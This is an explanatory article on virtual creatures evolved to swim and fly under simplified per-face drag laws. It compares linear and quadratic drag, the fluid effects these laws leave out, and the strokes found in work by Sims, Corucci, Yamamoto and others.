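# Virtual creatures evolved to swim and fly under simplified surface drag

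## How creatures are evolved in a simulated fluid

A virtual creature is a simulated body made of jointed blocks or soft material. A computer program searches for its shape, its muscle control or both. Since 1994, researchers in computer animation, artificial life and robotics have evolved such creatures to walk, jump, swim and fly. For swimming and flying, they have often simplified the fluid drastically. The program calculates a resisting force on each surface of the body from that surface's velocity alone, then adds up the forces. The water or air never moves. This scheme, called per-face drag, takes little enough computation to run many thousands of times. The resulting creatures paddle with flippers, wind along like water snakes or flap like bats, but their success in simulation does not establish that they could move through real water or air.

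### Variation, testing and selection

Sims (1994) describes the method in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. A computer program keeps a population of several hundred creatures, each grown from coded instructions that serve as its genes. The program tests every creature at one task, such as swimming, and keeps the best performers. It then copies their genes, combines genes from different parents, makes random changes, grows a new population, and repeats the process. Many of the changes are harmful or have no effect, but a few help, and the creatures swim better after dozens of rounds.

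Nobody designs the stroke, the repeated pattern of joint or body motion that moves the creature. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare this kind of selection to horse breeding, with the breeder replaced by a fitness function, a rule that turns the result of a test into a number. For a swimmer, the number is usually some version of the distance covered in a set time. Selection uses only this number, so two strokes that cover the same distance have the same chance of offspring, even if one is ugly or would not work in a river.

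Some later projects use reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They keep the creature's body fixed and train only its controller, which the program adjusts by trial and error according to a reward. The resulting behavior depends on how the reward is defined, just as evolved behavior depends on the fitness score.

Evolving creatures takes many tests, and the fluid forces must be computed at every step of each one. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs and generally used 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, so a single run required well over 10,000 tests. Each test covered 10 to 50 seconds of simulated time, so even a short run involved more than a day of simulated swimming. One PC completed a run in four to eight hours, helped by a rule that stopped testing hopeless creatures early. Reinforcement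 learning can need even more simulation. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at millions of interactions with the simulator.

### How a fluid pushes on a moving body

A fluid exerts force on a submerged body only at the body's surface, through pressure at right angles to the surface and friction along it. Drag, lift and added mass are names for parts of the total force.

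Drag is the part that opposes the motion. Some of it is friction. The layer of water touching the skin moves with the skin, the next layer lags behind, and viscosity, the fluid's resistance to being sheared, turns the difference into a backward pull. The rest is pressure: fluid piles up in front of the body and does not close neatly behind it, so the pressure is higher at the front than at the back. The balance between viscosity and the inertia of the fluid depends on the size and speed of the body as well as on the fluid, and a single quantity, the Reynolds number, captures it:

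Re = ρUL/η

Here ρ is the fluid's density and η its viscosity, and U is the body's speed and L its length. *An introduction to the hydrodynamics of locomotion on small scales* (Lauga, 2014) shows that drag is proportional to speed where viscosity dominates, scaling as ηLU, and to the square of speed where inertia dominates, scaling as ρU²L². The Reynolds number is the ratio of the inertial drag to the viscous drag.

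Lauga gives a Reynolds number of about 0.00006 for an *E. coli* bacterium 2 micrometres long swimming at 30 micrometres a second. Fish typically fall between 1,000 and 1,000,000, according to *Universal Scaling Laws for a Generic Swimmer Model* (2024). A duck flying at 20 metres a second has a Reynolds number of 300,000 in the table that *Low Reynolds number flows* (2018) takes from the biologist Steven Vogel. An animal can move from one regime to the other as it grows. Viscosity dominates the swimming of fish larvae, which are typically under 5 millimetres long, while inertia dominates the swimming of adults, according to *Comprehensive scaling laws across animals, microorganisms and plants* (2025).

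Lauga illustrates the Reynolds number with the distance a swimmer coasts after it stops stroking. A person in a pool coasts for roughly a body length, while a bacterium coasts for a fraction of its length about equal to its Reynolds number. For *E. coli*, that distance is a tenth of a nanometre, the width of an atom. Choosing a drag law for a simulator therefore means assuming what sort of animal is swimming. Sims made the force proportional to speed, as it is for bacteria, but applied it to creatures that look and move like much larger animals.

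Lift is the part of the fluid's force at right angles to the motion. A slightly tilted wing deflects air downward, and the air pushes the wing up. The flow around a lifting wing has a net rotation, called circulation, and whenever the circulation changes, the wing sheds a vortex of the opposite rotation. Fish use lift too, since the lift on a tail fin sweeping sideways can point forward.

To speed up a fin, a fish must also speed up the water around it, so the fin behaves as though it were heavier than it is. This extra mass is called added mass. *Swimming, flying, and diving behaviors from a unified 2D potential model* (Jung, 2021) calculates it for a thin plate moving broadside in an idealized fluid without friction. The added mass per unit of the plate's length is ρπc², where ρ is the fluid's density and c is half the plate's width. This equals the mass of a cylinder of fluid as wide as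 the plate. For a plate 10 centimetres wide, it is nearly 8 kilograms per metre in water and about 9 grams per metre in air. Added mass has an effect only when the speed changes; in Jung's calculation, the pressure difference across a submerged plate vanishes at constant speed. A drag law, by contrast, gives a force even at constant speed, and that force does not depend on acceleration.

A swimming or flying body also leaves a wake of moving fluid that lasts for a while, much of it vortices shed from the edges of fins and wings. *Bridging Biology and Engineering*, a review of flapping flight, describes the wakes of birds as vortex structures from which one could infer the history of lift and thrust. How much of the force leaves such a trace depends on the stroke. When a large bird beats its wings slowly relative to its forward speed, circulation should supply most of the lift and added mass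 little of it, by the reasoning in *Numerical assessment of wake-based estimation of instantaneous lift in flapping flight*. The wake also affects the swimmer, because a fish's tail moves through water that the head and flanks have already set moving, and each beat meets the remaining flow from the one before.

### Computing the fluid, or only the surfaces

A full fluid solver simulates the motion of the fluid around the body. It divides the surrounding space into cells, or represents the fluid as particles, and tracks the velocity and pressure throughout. It updates them at each small time step using the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to each parcel of fluid, or an equivalent scheme. A freely swimming body also needs two-way coupling. The moving skin drives the fluid that touches it, the fluid's pressure and friction push the body, and the body's new motion affects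 the fluid at the next step. Drag, lift, added mass and the wake all result from this calculation, without separate formulas.

Simulating the fluid itself takes a lot of arithmetic. A three-dimensional grid with only 100 cells along each side has a million cells, and the solver must update them at every step. Simplified surface drag is calculated only for the creature's faces, and a creature made of ten blocks has 60 of them.

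The program computes per-face drag using only the faces of the creature's body. For each face, it takes the velocity, usually just the part at right angles to the face (the normal velocity), and computes an opposing force that grows with the face's area. This is enough for swimming because a tail that sweeps sideways at a slant is pushed at right angles to its surface, and part of that push points forward.

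Michelis, Obayashi and colleagues (2026) call such models stateless in *Simple Models, Real Swimming*, because the force depends on the state of the swimmer but not on the state of the fluid. If the creature stops, the force drops to zero at once, whereas real water would keep swirling past it. Walls and other swimmers cannot affect the creature through the water. Added mass is missing unless the programmer includes a term for it, as some do. The model that Michelis and colleagues use is also stateless, but it is more detailed than per-face drag because it treats the body as a chain of ellipsoids and has separate terms for lift and added mass.

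Their simulated fish runs about 15 times faster than real time on a desktop processor. They contrast this with an earlier project on a two-dimensional fish, in which training in a fast neural-network substitute took less than an hour and fine-tuning in a full solver took 16 days. At the speed of their fish, 10,000 evolutionary tests of ten seconds each would take about two hours. In a solver that needed a minute of computing for every simulated second, they would take about ten weeks. Parallel hardware narrows the gap, and Maloney and colleagues point to a robotic-fish controller that another team trained inside a full solver in hours. But evolving a body along with its controller is a larger search than training one controller for one body.

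Checking a result against simulated water does not guarantee the right answer, because the check depends on the solver's accuracy. Michelis and colleagues warn that the material point method, a particle-based technique, produces good-looking flow but can get the forces on a body wrong.

### Swimmers and flyers since 1994

Two works from 1994 became models for later research. Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of block creatures together. In *Artificial Fishes*, Tu and Terzopoulos built fish from springs and point masses, computed the water force on each surface triangle, and tuned the swimming controllers by hand. Ventrella's *Sexual Swimmers* put two-dimensional creatures in a pond without flow or wakes. It had no explicit fitness function, and the creatures that reached food and mates left offspring. Around 2001, faster PCs led to several re-implementations, including Taylor and Massey's.

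Flying creatures came soon after. Shim and Kim (2003), in *Generating Flying Creatures using Body-Brain Co-Evolution*, evolved flapping wings made of triangular patches, and Shim and Kim (2006), in *Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising*, focused on efficient flight. Yamamoto (2010) made creatures with several pairs of wings fly using a simplified drag calculation. From 2016, researchers evolved soft-bodied swimmers. The two fish projects of 2026 started instead with a real robot and fitted the coefficients of a simple fluid model until the simulated fish swam like the robot.

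### What a good score is evidence of

An optimizer keeps whatever scores well in its simulator. A creature may score well because its stroke is good or because the fluid model gives that stroke more thrust than water would, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Even if a drag model is right on average, it may overestimate the thrust of some strokes and underestimate that of others. A search that compares ten thousand strokes and keeps the fastest will favor the overestimated ones, whereas a stroke picked for unrelated reasons will have a typical error. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution amplifies small flaws in simulated physics in general. Some of Sims's early swimmers got their speed from an arithmetic error.

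In the work of Maloney and colleagues, the fluid model itself may have produced an unrealistic stroke. Thrust in their simulator depends on the square of the tail's speed, and that speed depends on amplitude times frequency. A 30-degree sweep once a second therefore produces the same thrust as a 3-degree sweep ten times a second. A controller with no restrictions on how it moved the tail settled on a small, fast flutter. The team reasonably expected the flutter to fail in a real pool but never tested it on the robot. A second controller, trained in the same kind of wakeless fluid but restricted to slower beats, did steer the robot fish to targets, so strokes found in a crude fluid model can still work in water.

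An animator may only need a creature that looks right. Physical accuracy starts to matter when someone uses the simulator to judge a design or controller, for example to decide which robotic fish to build. The score then replaces a trial in water, and the search has had thousands of chances to find motions for which the score is a poor predictor. Checking the model on a few ordinary strokes provides limited assurance, because the search can end up with very different ones. Michelis and colleagues matched their robot's cruising speed well over a range of tail-beat frequencies, but they still think that optimizing its shape would take a more expressive fluid model. This leaves the question of which evolved strokes got their speed from the drag model, and what happened to them once the fluid could move.

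## Writing the drag force on each surface

Per-face drag depends on a surface's area, A, and its normal velocity, vₙ. If v is the velocity of the surface through the fluid and n is a vector of length one pointing straight out of the body, then vₙ = v·n. The value of vₙ is positive where the surface advances into the fluid and negative where it retreats. Researchers have chosen different rules for how steeply the force grows with speed and which surfaces it acts on, and a stroke that works well under one set of rules may do badly under another.

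### Force in proportion to speed

Sims used the linear law. Each exposed moving surface meets a force that opposes its normal velocity and grows in proportion to its area and speed:

F = −k A vₙ n

The constant k sets how strongly the fluid resists. A surface that slides along its own plane has no normal velocity, so no drag acts on it. Sims presented the formula as a simple approximation that made swimming and paddling look realistic enough for animation.

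Tu and Terzopoulos applied the same law to the triangles that make up the skin of their fish, with k set to 1, and divided each triangle's force equally among the point masses at its three corners. They justified the linear law by the inertia of the water that a swinging tail displaces, taking the reaction force to be proportional to the volume displaced per second, A vₙ. But an argument from inertia leads to a force that grows with the square of speed, because the tail must also bring the displaced water up to roughly its own speed. It therefore transfers momentum of about ρAvₙ² each second, where ρ is the fluid's density.

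The two-dimensional creatures of *Sexual Swimmers* consist of line segments that represent thin cylinders. The force on a segment is proportional to a friction constant and to the sine of the angle between the segment and its direction of motion. The sine is 1 when the segment moves broadside and 0 when it moves lengthwise. Speed multiplied by this sine is the normal velocity, so this is the same idea in two dimensions. In *GenePool*, Ventrella compares a body part to a canoe paddle, which drives the canoe when the blade sweeps broadside but does little when thrust in along its axis.

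Ventrella's program sums the forces on the segments, and their torques about the centre of mass, to get the acceleration of the whole swimmer. The joints follow their programmed angles regardless of the water's resistance, so every limb is strong enough to complete its stroke. A swimmer still uses energy, which the program estimates from the total force exerted on the water.

### Force in proportion to speed squared

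Yamamoto, Iwadate and colleagues (2010), in *Development of Virtual Robot Based on Autonomous Behavior Acquisition*, used the quadratic law, which engineers apply to a plate in a steady flow:

F = −½ ρ C A |vₙ| vₙ n

Here C is the drag coefficient. The product |vₙ|vₙ has the magnitude of vₙ² but keeps the sign of vₙ, so the force still opposes the motion. Yamamoto and colleagues set C to 1.5 for every object, a general value for flat plates and rectangular bars. The true coefficient depends on a body's shape and size and normally has to be measured experimentally, which is impractical for arbitrary shapes. They wrote their own drag model because their physics engine, PhysX, could simulate a fluid made of particles but not the fluid's effect on solid bodies.

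*Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, 2017) applies the same form of drag force, also with a coefficient of 1.5, to soft creatures made of small cubes called voxels. A mesh of triangles covers the creature and deforms with it. The program calculates the drag on each triangle from the triangle's current area and the underlying voxel's velocity along the triangle's normal, so a stretched patch of skin meets more drag than a relaxed one. It then applies these forces to the voxels. A voxel with no neighbours can receive drag from 12 triangles, two on each of its six sides. Gravity is zero, so every creature is neutrally buoyant.

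Consider a square face 10 centimetres across, with an area of 0.01 square metres, moving broadside through water with a drag coefficient of 1.5. At 0.5 metres a second, the quadratic law gives a drag of ½ × 1000 × 1.5 × 0.01 × 0.5² = 1.875 newtons. At 1 metre a second it gives 7.5 newtons, four times as much. A linear law that matches the quadratic one at 0.5 metres a second gives only 3.75 newtons at 1 metre a second. Below 0.5 metres a second, the linear law overestimates the drag. At 0.1 metres a second it gives 0.375 newtons, five times the quadratic figure of 0.075.

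A linear law with a single value of k therefore cannot match the quadratic law on a creature whose parts move at different speeds. A flipper usually beats faster than the body moves forward. A k that gives the right drag at the flipper's speed overstates the resistance on the slower body, while a k fitted to the body's speed understates the push from the flipper. Either error makes a paddling creature swim more slowly than it would under the quadratic law.

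The coefficient matters too. In *Artificial Flying Creature by Flapping*, from the same laboratory as Yamamoto's study, Furukawa, Morinaga and colleagues (2010) compared the quadratic law with a full fluid solver. They tilted a rectangular object in a steady flow in steps of 15 degrees and calculated the average pressure on it by both methods. To match solver results for a coefficient of 2.0, they had to use 1.15 in the surface law. Using 2.0 there would have overstated the pressure by about 74 percent. This calibration is useful, but it covers only one shape in a steady flow, and the flow around a flapping wing is never steady.

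An error in the drag coefficient matters more in air than in water. A neutrally buoyant swimmer's thrust and resistance come from the same drag law, so raising the coefficient raises both. If the joints move the same way and the fluid forces are large compared with the body's inertia, the swimming speed hardly changes, though the muscles must work harder. A flyer's weight does not depend on the coefficient, so overestimating the coefficient by 74 percent would let the same wing beat support 74 percent more weight.

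### Leading and trailing faces

Sims's rule applies drag to every exposed moving surface, so when a block moves through water, the force acts on both its front and back faces. Yamamoto and colleagues counted only surfaces moving outward, such as the front face, and so did Tu and Terzopoulos.

For a rigid rectangular block, counting drag on both the front and back faces instead of only one makes little difference. Points directly opposite each other on the two faces have equal and opposite normal velocities, even while the block turns. As long as no attached part covers either face, counting both therefore doubles the force, and halving the drag constant corrects for this.

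Whether drag acts on every face or only on advancing faces matters for tapered shapes. A rigid cone meets the same drag point-first as base-first if every face counts, but less drag point-first if only advancing faces count. In the second case, shaking the cone back and forth at equal speeds pushes it toward its point. Water has a similar effect on cones and cups at the scale of fish, which favours counting only advancing faces.

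### Spreading the force over a surface

A turning surface has no single velocity. Take a flat paddle of length L and width w that turns about one end at angular speed ω. A point at distance r from the pivot moves at speed ωr, so under the quadratic law a thin strip of length dr at that point feels a force of

½ ρ C w (ωr)² dr

Adding up the forces on the strips from the pivot to the tip gives a total force of ½ρCwω² × L³/3. Multiplying each strip's force by its distance from the pivot before adding gives a total torque of ½ρCwω² × L⁴/4.

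If the program applies a single force at the centre of the paddle, using the centre's speed, ωL/2, the force is ½ρCwω² × L³/4, three quarters of the correct value, and the torque is ½ρCwω² × L⁴/8, half the correct value. This shortcut underestimates the effect of the outer part of the paddle, which moves fastest and has the most leverage. Under the linear law, it gives the exact force but only three quarters of the correct torque.

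An optimizer can exploit this. The joint works against half the correct torque but produces three quarters of the correct thrust, so each unit of muscle torque yields one and a half times as much thrust as it should. The error is even worse for a paddle that spins about its own centre, because the centre doesn't move and, with a single force per face, the paddle spins without resistance.

Dividing the paddle into patches removes most of the error. With n equal patches along its length, the calculated force is too low by a fraction 1/(4n²) and the torque by 1/(2n²). Two patches give 94 percent of the correct force and 88 percent of the torque, and four give 98 and 97 percent. Yamamoto and colleagues split each triangle of a body's surface into smaller triangles of equal area for this reason. The voxels of the soft creatures serve the same purpose, and the calculated torque on a limb ten voxels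 long would be within half a percent of the correct value. Vortex Studio's *Fluid Interaction Technical Notes*, written for users of a commercial simulator, recommend a reasonably fine mesh of nearly equilateral triangles.

MuJoCo's *Fluid forces*, part of the documentation for a physics engine popular in robotics, describes a simple model that treats each body as a box instead of dividing its surface into patches. The model calculates one force from the box's velocity and one torque from its rotation, using a formula that already sums the torque over the surface. A spinning plate therefore meets resistance, which a single force at its center would not provide. But the drag on a surface depends on the square of its total speed, and squaring the two motions separately leaves out the term that depends on both. For the paddle turning about one end, the box model gives three quarters of the correct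 force and five eighths of the correct torque, only a little better than the shortcut.

### What the laws leave out

In still fluid, neither law can supply a creature with energy, because the force always opposes the surface's normal velocity. But leaving out the other fluid effects can make some motions take less energy than they would in water or air, or deprive a creature of thrust that a real animal would have.

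Both laws leave out friction along the surface. Under the quadratic law, a square plate 10 centimetres across and 2 millimetres thick, moving edge-on through water at 1 metre a second, has 0.15 newtons of drag on its leading edge and none on its broad sides. Real friction on those sides would add about 0.04 newtons, by the standard formula for smooth flow along a flat plate. This is small compared with the 7.5 newtons of drag on the plate when it moves broadside, so leaving out friction gives a fin of this size only a small advantage when it turns edge-on for its return stroke.

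Sims's law underestimates lengthwise drag far more at the scale of bacteria, where a linear law is physically correct. A slim rod at that scale meets at most about twice as much resistance moving sideways as lengthwise. Under Sims's law, a thin enough rod meets almost no resistance lengthwise, which gives an unrealistic advantage to any creature that swims by sliding along its own length.

Added mass is also missing, so a creature can start, stop and reverse its limbs without having to accelerate any water. By Jung's formula, the 10-centimetre plate carries up to 0.8 kilograms of water with it, though the true figure for a square is lower because water escapes around all four edges. Bringing the plate to 1 metre a second in a fifth of a second would take up to 4 newtons of extra force, about half the drag at full speed, and doing it in a twentieth of a second would take up to 16. Leaving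 out added mass therefore helps a creature more when it flutters faster. But animals also use added mass to swim, and a creature without it can't propel itself by squirting water backward as a squid does.

Experiments on accelerating plates show that adding a single term would not fully fix this. In *Drag force on an accelerating submerged plate*, Grift, Vijayaragavan and colleagues (2019) measured the drag on a plate and the flow around it, including the vortices that form as it starts moving. The drag kept growing during a long acceleration, and they could not capture it with one added-mass coefficient. In *Drag Force on a Starting Plate*, Reijtenbagh, Tummers and Westerweel (2023) found that the force scales with the square root of the acceleration, whereas textbook added mass would make it proportional to the acceleration. They traced the effect to vorticity, or local spin in the fluid,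 which forms at the plate's surface and then moves with the flow. The force at any moment therefore depends on how the plate moved earlier, which a stateless law cannot capture.

Leaving out lift mostly puts the creature at a disadvantage. Per-face drag gives a slanted plate only a weak sideways push. At an angle of 10 degrees to its path, the plate's normal velocity is 17 percent of its speed, so the quadratic law gives it only 3 percent of the broadside force. A real plate at that angle gets several times more, because the fluid flows around its edges and over its back, where the pressure drops. Lift-and-drag laws for wings are meant to restore this force. Furukawa and colleagues left out lift because they argued that a creature lacks the power to fly as fast as an airplane, and left out vortices because they did not expect their creatures to flap as fast as insects. The first argument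 is weak, since gliding birds stay up on lift at far lower speeds than airplanes.

The model has no edge vortices or wake, so each surface meets undisturbed fluid, even if another limb has just swept through the same place. Ten oars in a row produce ten times the thrust of one, however closely they are spaced, whereas in water the later oars would push on fluid that the earlier ones had already set moving backward. Furukawa and colleagues simulated flying creatures with up to twelve pairs of wings, and every pair met still air. A part trailing closely behind a wider one also meets full drag, although in water it might be largely sheltered.

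Yamamoto and colleagues modelled Leonardo da Vinci's aerial screw, a spiral sail 1.2 metres across that makes one and a half turns around a shaft, and drove it with a constant torque of 15 newton-metres. It wobbled but rose slightly. They noted that this contradicts the usual view that the machine cannot fly, and attributed the result to their air model, which ignores the airflow created by a fast-spinning wing. This explanation is plausible because a real screw would drag air around with it, so its blade would keep meeting air that was already moving. But they didn't repeat the test with moving air, and they chose a light screw and its motor, so the missing airflow may not fully explain the result.

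Corucci and colleagues wrote that their drag law neglects two components that matter a great deal for swimming, which they called the inertial and viscous terms. Their inertial terms cover the water's reaction to a jet or to an accelerating body part, such as a beating tail. Their viscous terms cover the vortices shed from the layer of fluid next to the skin, and the drag, lift and thrust that result. They therefore confined their conclusions to the simulated world. An earlier short paper by Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, *Evolving swimming soft-bodied creatures*, had noted that ignoring turbulence might limit the range of lifelike strokes.

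One of Corucci and colleagues' results shows why the restriction was needed. In their simulated water, the softest creatures swam fastest by a clear margin. The researchers note that this differs somewhat from experiments, in which stiffer appendages often produce more thrust. An engineer who relied on the simulation to choose a material for a swimming robot could easily choose one that was too soft.

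### Choosing a law

The choice between the linear and quadratic laws should depend on size and speed. MuJoCo's box model adds the two kinds of force together. For a cube 10 centimetres across in water, the two terms are equal at about 0.2 millimetres a second, and the quadratic term is far larger at any ordinary swimming speed. For them to be equal at 0.5 metres a second, the fluid would have to be about 2,700 times as viscous as water, roughly as thick as honey. A simulation of a fish-sized creature in water should therefore use the quadratic law.

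The linear law still has practical advantages. It needs only one constant, which an animator can adjust by eye, and its force rises less sharply at high speeds, so it is less likely to make the simulation unstable. Either law can cause instability if the time steps are too long, and MuJoCo's documentation recommends implicit integration, a more stable way of advancing the simulation, whenever fluid forces are on.

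Dividing surfaces into patches adds little computing time. Yamamoto and colleagues note that the time grows with the number of patches, but even with 16 patches on each face, a ten-block creature needs only 960 force calculations per step, far fewer than a full fluid solver needs. There is little reason to put a single force at the centre of a face, especially when the search favours any stroke that exploits the resulting error.

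Friction is simple to add to the drag force, since it needs only the tangential velocity and another coefficient. Added mass takes more care. If the program adds it as an ordinary force, that force and the acceleration depend on each other, which tends to make the simulation unstable, according to Vortex Studio. Vortex Studio instead adds the extra inertia to the body's mass before calculating the acceleration, and the user must supply that inertia as a table of 36 numbers for each body. This is reasonable for one ship, but an evolving creature may have a new shape in every test, so the builder needs a formula that calculates the inertia from the shape. MuJoCo's more detailed fluid model has one for ellipsoids.

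Lift raises the same difficulty, because it depends on the wing's shape and angle to the flow. Each added term also needs at least one more coefficient. A measured coefficient improves the model, but creatures can evolve to exploit errors in a guessed one. A creature that flies because its lift coefficient is overestimated is no more believable than one that flies on drag alone.

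## Evolving a swimmer and the strokes that appeared

The drag law determines how the simulated water pushes on a body, but the strokes that evolve also depend on the score and on which bodies and controllers the search can produce. Sims's block creatures show how much these choices matter, and later projects that chose differently evolved quite different swimmers.

### Growing a body from a graph

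The genes of a Sims creature are a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. Each node describes one kind of block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that holds it to its parent block, and the angle beyond which a spring pushes the joint back. Each connection specifies where on the parent the new block attaches, at what angle and scale, and whether the block is mirrored. The program starts at one node, the root, and follows the connections, adding a block each time it arrives at a node.

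The graph can contain loops. A node that connects to itself produces a chain of blocks, up to a limit set by the genes, so one node can describe a long snake. Two connections from the body to the same flipper node, one of them mirrored, produce a matching pair, and a mutation that lengthens the flipper in that node lengthens both. If every block had its own genes, the same change would take two mutations, and the creature would probably swim crookedly after the first.

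Each node also contains a smaller graph of neurons, which the program copies along with the block. Each neuron is a simple function with up to three inputs. Sims provided 23 kinds, including sums, comparisons and two oscillators, which produce a rhythm even when their inputs are constant. One oscillator connected to one joint can make a tail wag. Neurons can exchange signals with those in neighbouring blocks and with a central group that belongs to no block, so limbs can coordinate their movements. If each segment of a snake passes its signal on after a short delay, the bends travel down the body as a wave.

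Sims used touch sensors for land creatures and light sensors for creatures that had to follow a light. Swimmers that didn't have to follow a light could sense only their joint angles, so they had no direct information about the water or their own speed.

Each muscle has a maximum force, proportional to the largest cross-section of the blocks it joins. A creature twice as long, wide and deep therefore has four times the strength but eight times the mass. Without this limit, a creature could swim faster by mutating stronger muscles, whatever its stroke.

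### Breeding and testing

A run starts with 300 random graphs. The program gives zero to any creature that has too many blocks, or overlapping blocks that the program cannot push apart. It tests the others in the simulated water for about ten seconds each. To save time, it stops a test early if the creature isn't moving or is doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous round.

The best 60 of the 300 creatures survive, and their offspring fill the other 240 places. Parents with higher scores have more offspring. About 40 percent of the offspring are mutated copies of one parent, 30 percent come from crossover and 30 percent from grafting. In crossover, the program lines up the nodes of two parents and copies from one of them, switching to the other at one or more points. In grafting, it redirects a connection in one parent to a node in the other, so an entire flipper can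 move to a new body with its neurons intact. Mutation mostly makes small changes to the numbers in the graph, but can also add nodes and add or remove connections.

Sims's runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, and a run of 100 generations produced about 24,000 creatures. A long run took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. The creatures in one population tended to become alike, but separate runs could end with completely different strokes, so Sims ran many independent simulations and picked out the most successful creatures.

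The parallel computer may have influenced the results slightly. To keep all the processors busy, the program started each new generation before the slowest tests had finished and left the creatures still being tested out of that round. Complex creatures take longer to simulate, so some of them probably had fewer offspring as a result.

### The swimming score

The score is based on the speed of the creature's centre of mass, and several details of the test stop creatures from raising it without swimming. Gravity is off, because otherwise a creature could score well by sinking. Sims had a similar problem on land, where creatures could gain speed by falling over, and solved it by letting each one settle on the ground before its test began.

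Measuring at the centre of mass prevents a creature from scoring by stretching out a limb. When a creature pushes one part of its body forward, the rest recoils, and the centre of mass stays where it was unless the water pushes back.

To discourage circling, Sims measured the greatest distance the creature reached from its starting point instead of the length of its path. A creature swimming at half a metre a second around a circle 1 metre across covers 5 metres in 10 seconds but never gets more than 1 metre from where it began.

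The score also gives extra weight to speed near the end of the test. Without this, a creature could score well by making one powerful sweep with a limb and gliding. To keep moving, it has to bring the limb back for another sweep, and the return must slow it less than the sweep sped it up.

The exact wording of such a rule matters. In *Physics-based Sphere Packing for Lagrangian Mesh Morphing*, Lin and Lipson (2026) improved soft swimmers using gradients instead of evolution. Gradients indicate how a small change in shape would alter the score, which here was the swimmer's forward displacement averaged over the second half of the test. Averaging smooths out the back-and-forth motion within each stroke, but it still rewards one early push. A swimmer that lunges 2 metres at the start and then stops scores 2, while one that swims steadily and reaches 2 metres at the end scores only 1.5, even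 though it would go much further in a longer test.

Sims's score doesn't account for energy use, so a creature that thrashes to gain a little speed beats one that swims almost as fast with far less effort. Sims suggested that future work could divide distance by energy used.

### The strokes Sims found

The search produced many simple creatures that paddled or wagged a tail. A few pulled themselves through the water with specialized sculling appendages. Some used a pair of symmetrical flippers, and others used many similar ones. Several runs produced a "watersnake", a chain of segments that swam by winding in a sinusoidal wave.

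Creatures that Sims evolved to follow a light could also steer. Some had fins that turned them toward the light, while others changed the angle of their paddles as they swam. Sims put a watersnake on land and continued its evolution until it crawled.

Sims reported no swimming speeds or efficiencies and did not compare any stroke with swimming in real water. Sims also did not give the creatures' sizes or the drag constant, so nobody can calculate a Reynolds number for them, and did not report how many runs ended with each stroke. The results therefore show that these strokes can evolve under the linear law, but not which is fastest or which the search finds most often.

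The strokes' lifelike look is weak evidence that the water model was right. The graph makes it easy for evolution to find matching flippers and repeated segments, and the oscillators do the same for regular beats. A different drag law might have produced much the same creatures and changed only which swam fastest.

### Soft swimmers with a limited supply of muscle

Corucci and colleagues evolved soft bodies made of voxels. Each body's genes are two networks that turn a voxel's position into its properties. The first determines whether the voxel exists and whether it is muscle or passive tissue, and the second sets the timing of the muscle. All the muscle in a body swells and shrinks at one frequency, but each voxel can be at a different point in the cycle. Because neighbouring voxels have similar positions, they tend to get similar properties, which produces continuous patches of muscle.

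The program compares creatures on three measures: the distance travelled by the centre of mass, the percentage of voxels that are muscle, and the total number of voxels. It favours creatures that no rival matches or beats on all three, rather than combining the measures into one score by addition. A slow swimmer with very little muscle can therefore survive alongside a fast one with a lot.

Each test lasts a fixed number of muscle cycles rather than seconds, which removes most of the reward for beating faster. The force needed to accelerate the body through a given movement and quadratic drag both grow with the square of speed, so a creature that repeats the same movements twice as fast travels the same distance per cycle. Frequency still matters for a soft body because its springiness affects how far it bends at each frequency.

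Corucci and colleagues tried five material stiffnesses, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 megapascals, with 15 runs of 5,000 generations at each. In water, stiffer creatures travelled less far but used less muscle and less material, and the best compromise between distance and muscle came at 0.1 megapascals. On land, creatures of the softest material collapsed under their own weight, and performance improved with stiffness up to 1 megapascal and then levelled off.

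The softest swimmers led in distance per cycle. Their lead in metres per second would be smaller, because they also evolved lower frequencies and so their tests lasted longer. The muscle percentage, which Corucci and colleagues call energy, is only a rough guide to effort because it leaves out how often a voxel contracts and how much resistance it works against.

Most of the best swimmers beat tentacle-like appendages against the water, and many of these appendages were passive tissue moved by the rest of the body. Others flapped wings, undulated or pushed with an oscillating piston at the rear. Some of the stiffest swimmers vibrated by colliding with themselves, so the simulator's collision code may have contributed to their thrust. Some of the fastest creatures had a hollow body like a squid's mantle, but open at both ends. Closing the front would only have added resistance, because the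 drag law gives no thrust for squirting water.

Corucci and colleagues say their simple fluid model is why their swimmers are so similar, with most vaguely resembling jellyfish and none resembling fish. The model probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sims evolved tail waggers and watersnakes with a fluid model at least as simple. The muscles may have limited the strokes just as much, since they could only swell and shrink in a smooth rhythm, at one frequency for the entire body.

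The cubes may have limited them too. Part of the drag on a smooth, slanted fin pushes it sideways. If the same fin is made of cubes, its surface is stepped. When it moves straight toward one set of steps, the faces that point into the motion only resist it, and the other faces slide along their own planes and have no drag, so the sideways push disappears. It returns only when the body bends and tilts the cubes, which gives soft bodies another advantage. Lin and Lipson found that voxel versions of their smooth swimmers scored 32 to 63 percent lower, probably in part because they lost this sideways push.

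Corucci and colleagues also moved populations abruptly between land and water halfway through runs of 9,000 generations, using the 0.1-megapascal material. Creatures that started on land ended up swimming significantly worse than those that had always lived in water (p < 0.01). Creatures that started in water ended up walking somewhat better on average than those that had always lived on land, but the difference was not significant.

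The creatures that moved from land to water had only half as long to adapt to water, so the first result doesn't prove that starting on land is harmful. A fairer test would compare them with swimmers after 4,500 generations in water. The second result is more interesting because the former swimmers did at least as well on land as creatures that had twice as long to adapt to it. Some of the former swimmers had turned their tentacles into legs.

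### A salamander with a fixed body

Yamamoto and colleagues designed the body themselves and evolved only the controller. Their salamander has 20 parts and 13 powered joints. A neural network receives the light level, touch signals, and the angle and speed of each joint. It sets the strength and frequency of a sinusoidal torque at every joint. Evolution adjusts the network's weights but not its layout.

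The task was to reach a light. At each time step, the program adds the following to the salamander's score:

−C₁D − C₂E + C₃S

D is the distance to the light, E is the energy used, and S measures how directly the salamander faces the light. The three constants weight these terms. Because distance counts against the salamander at every step, it scores better by arriving early.

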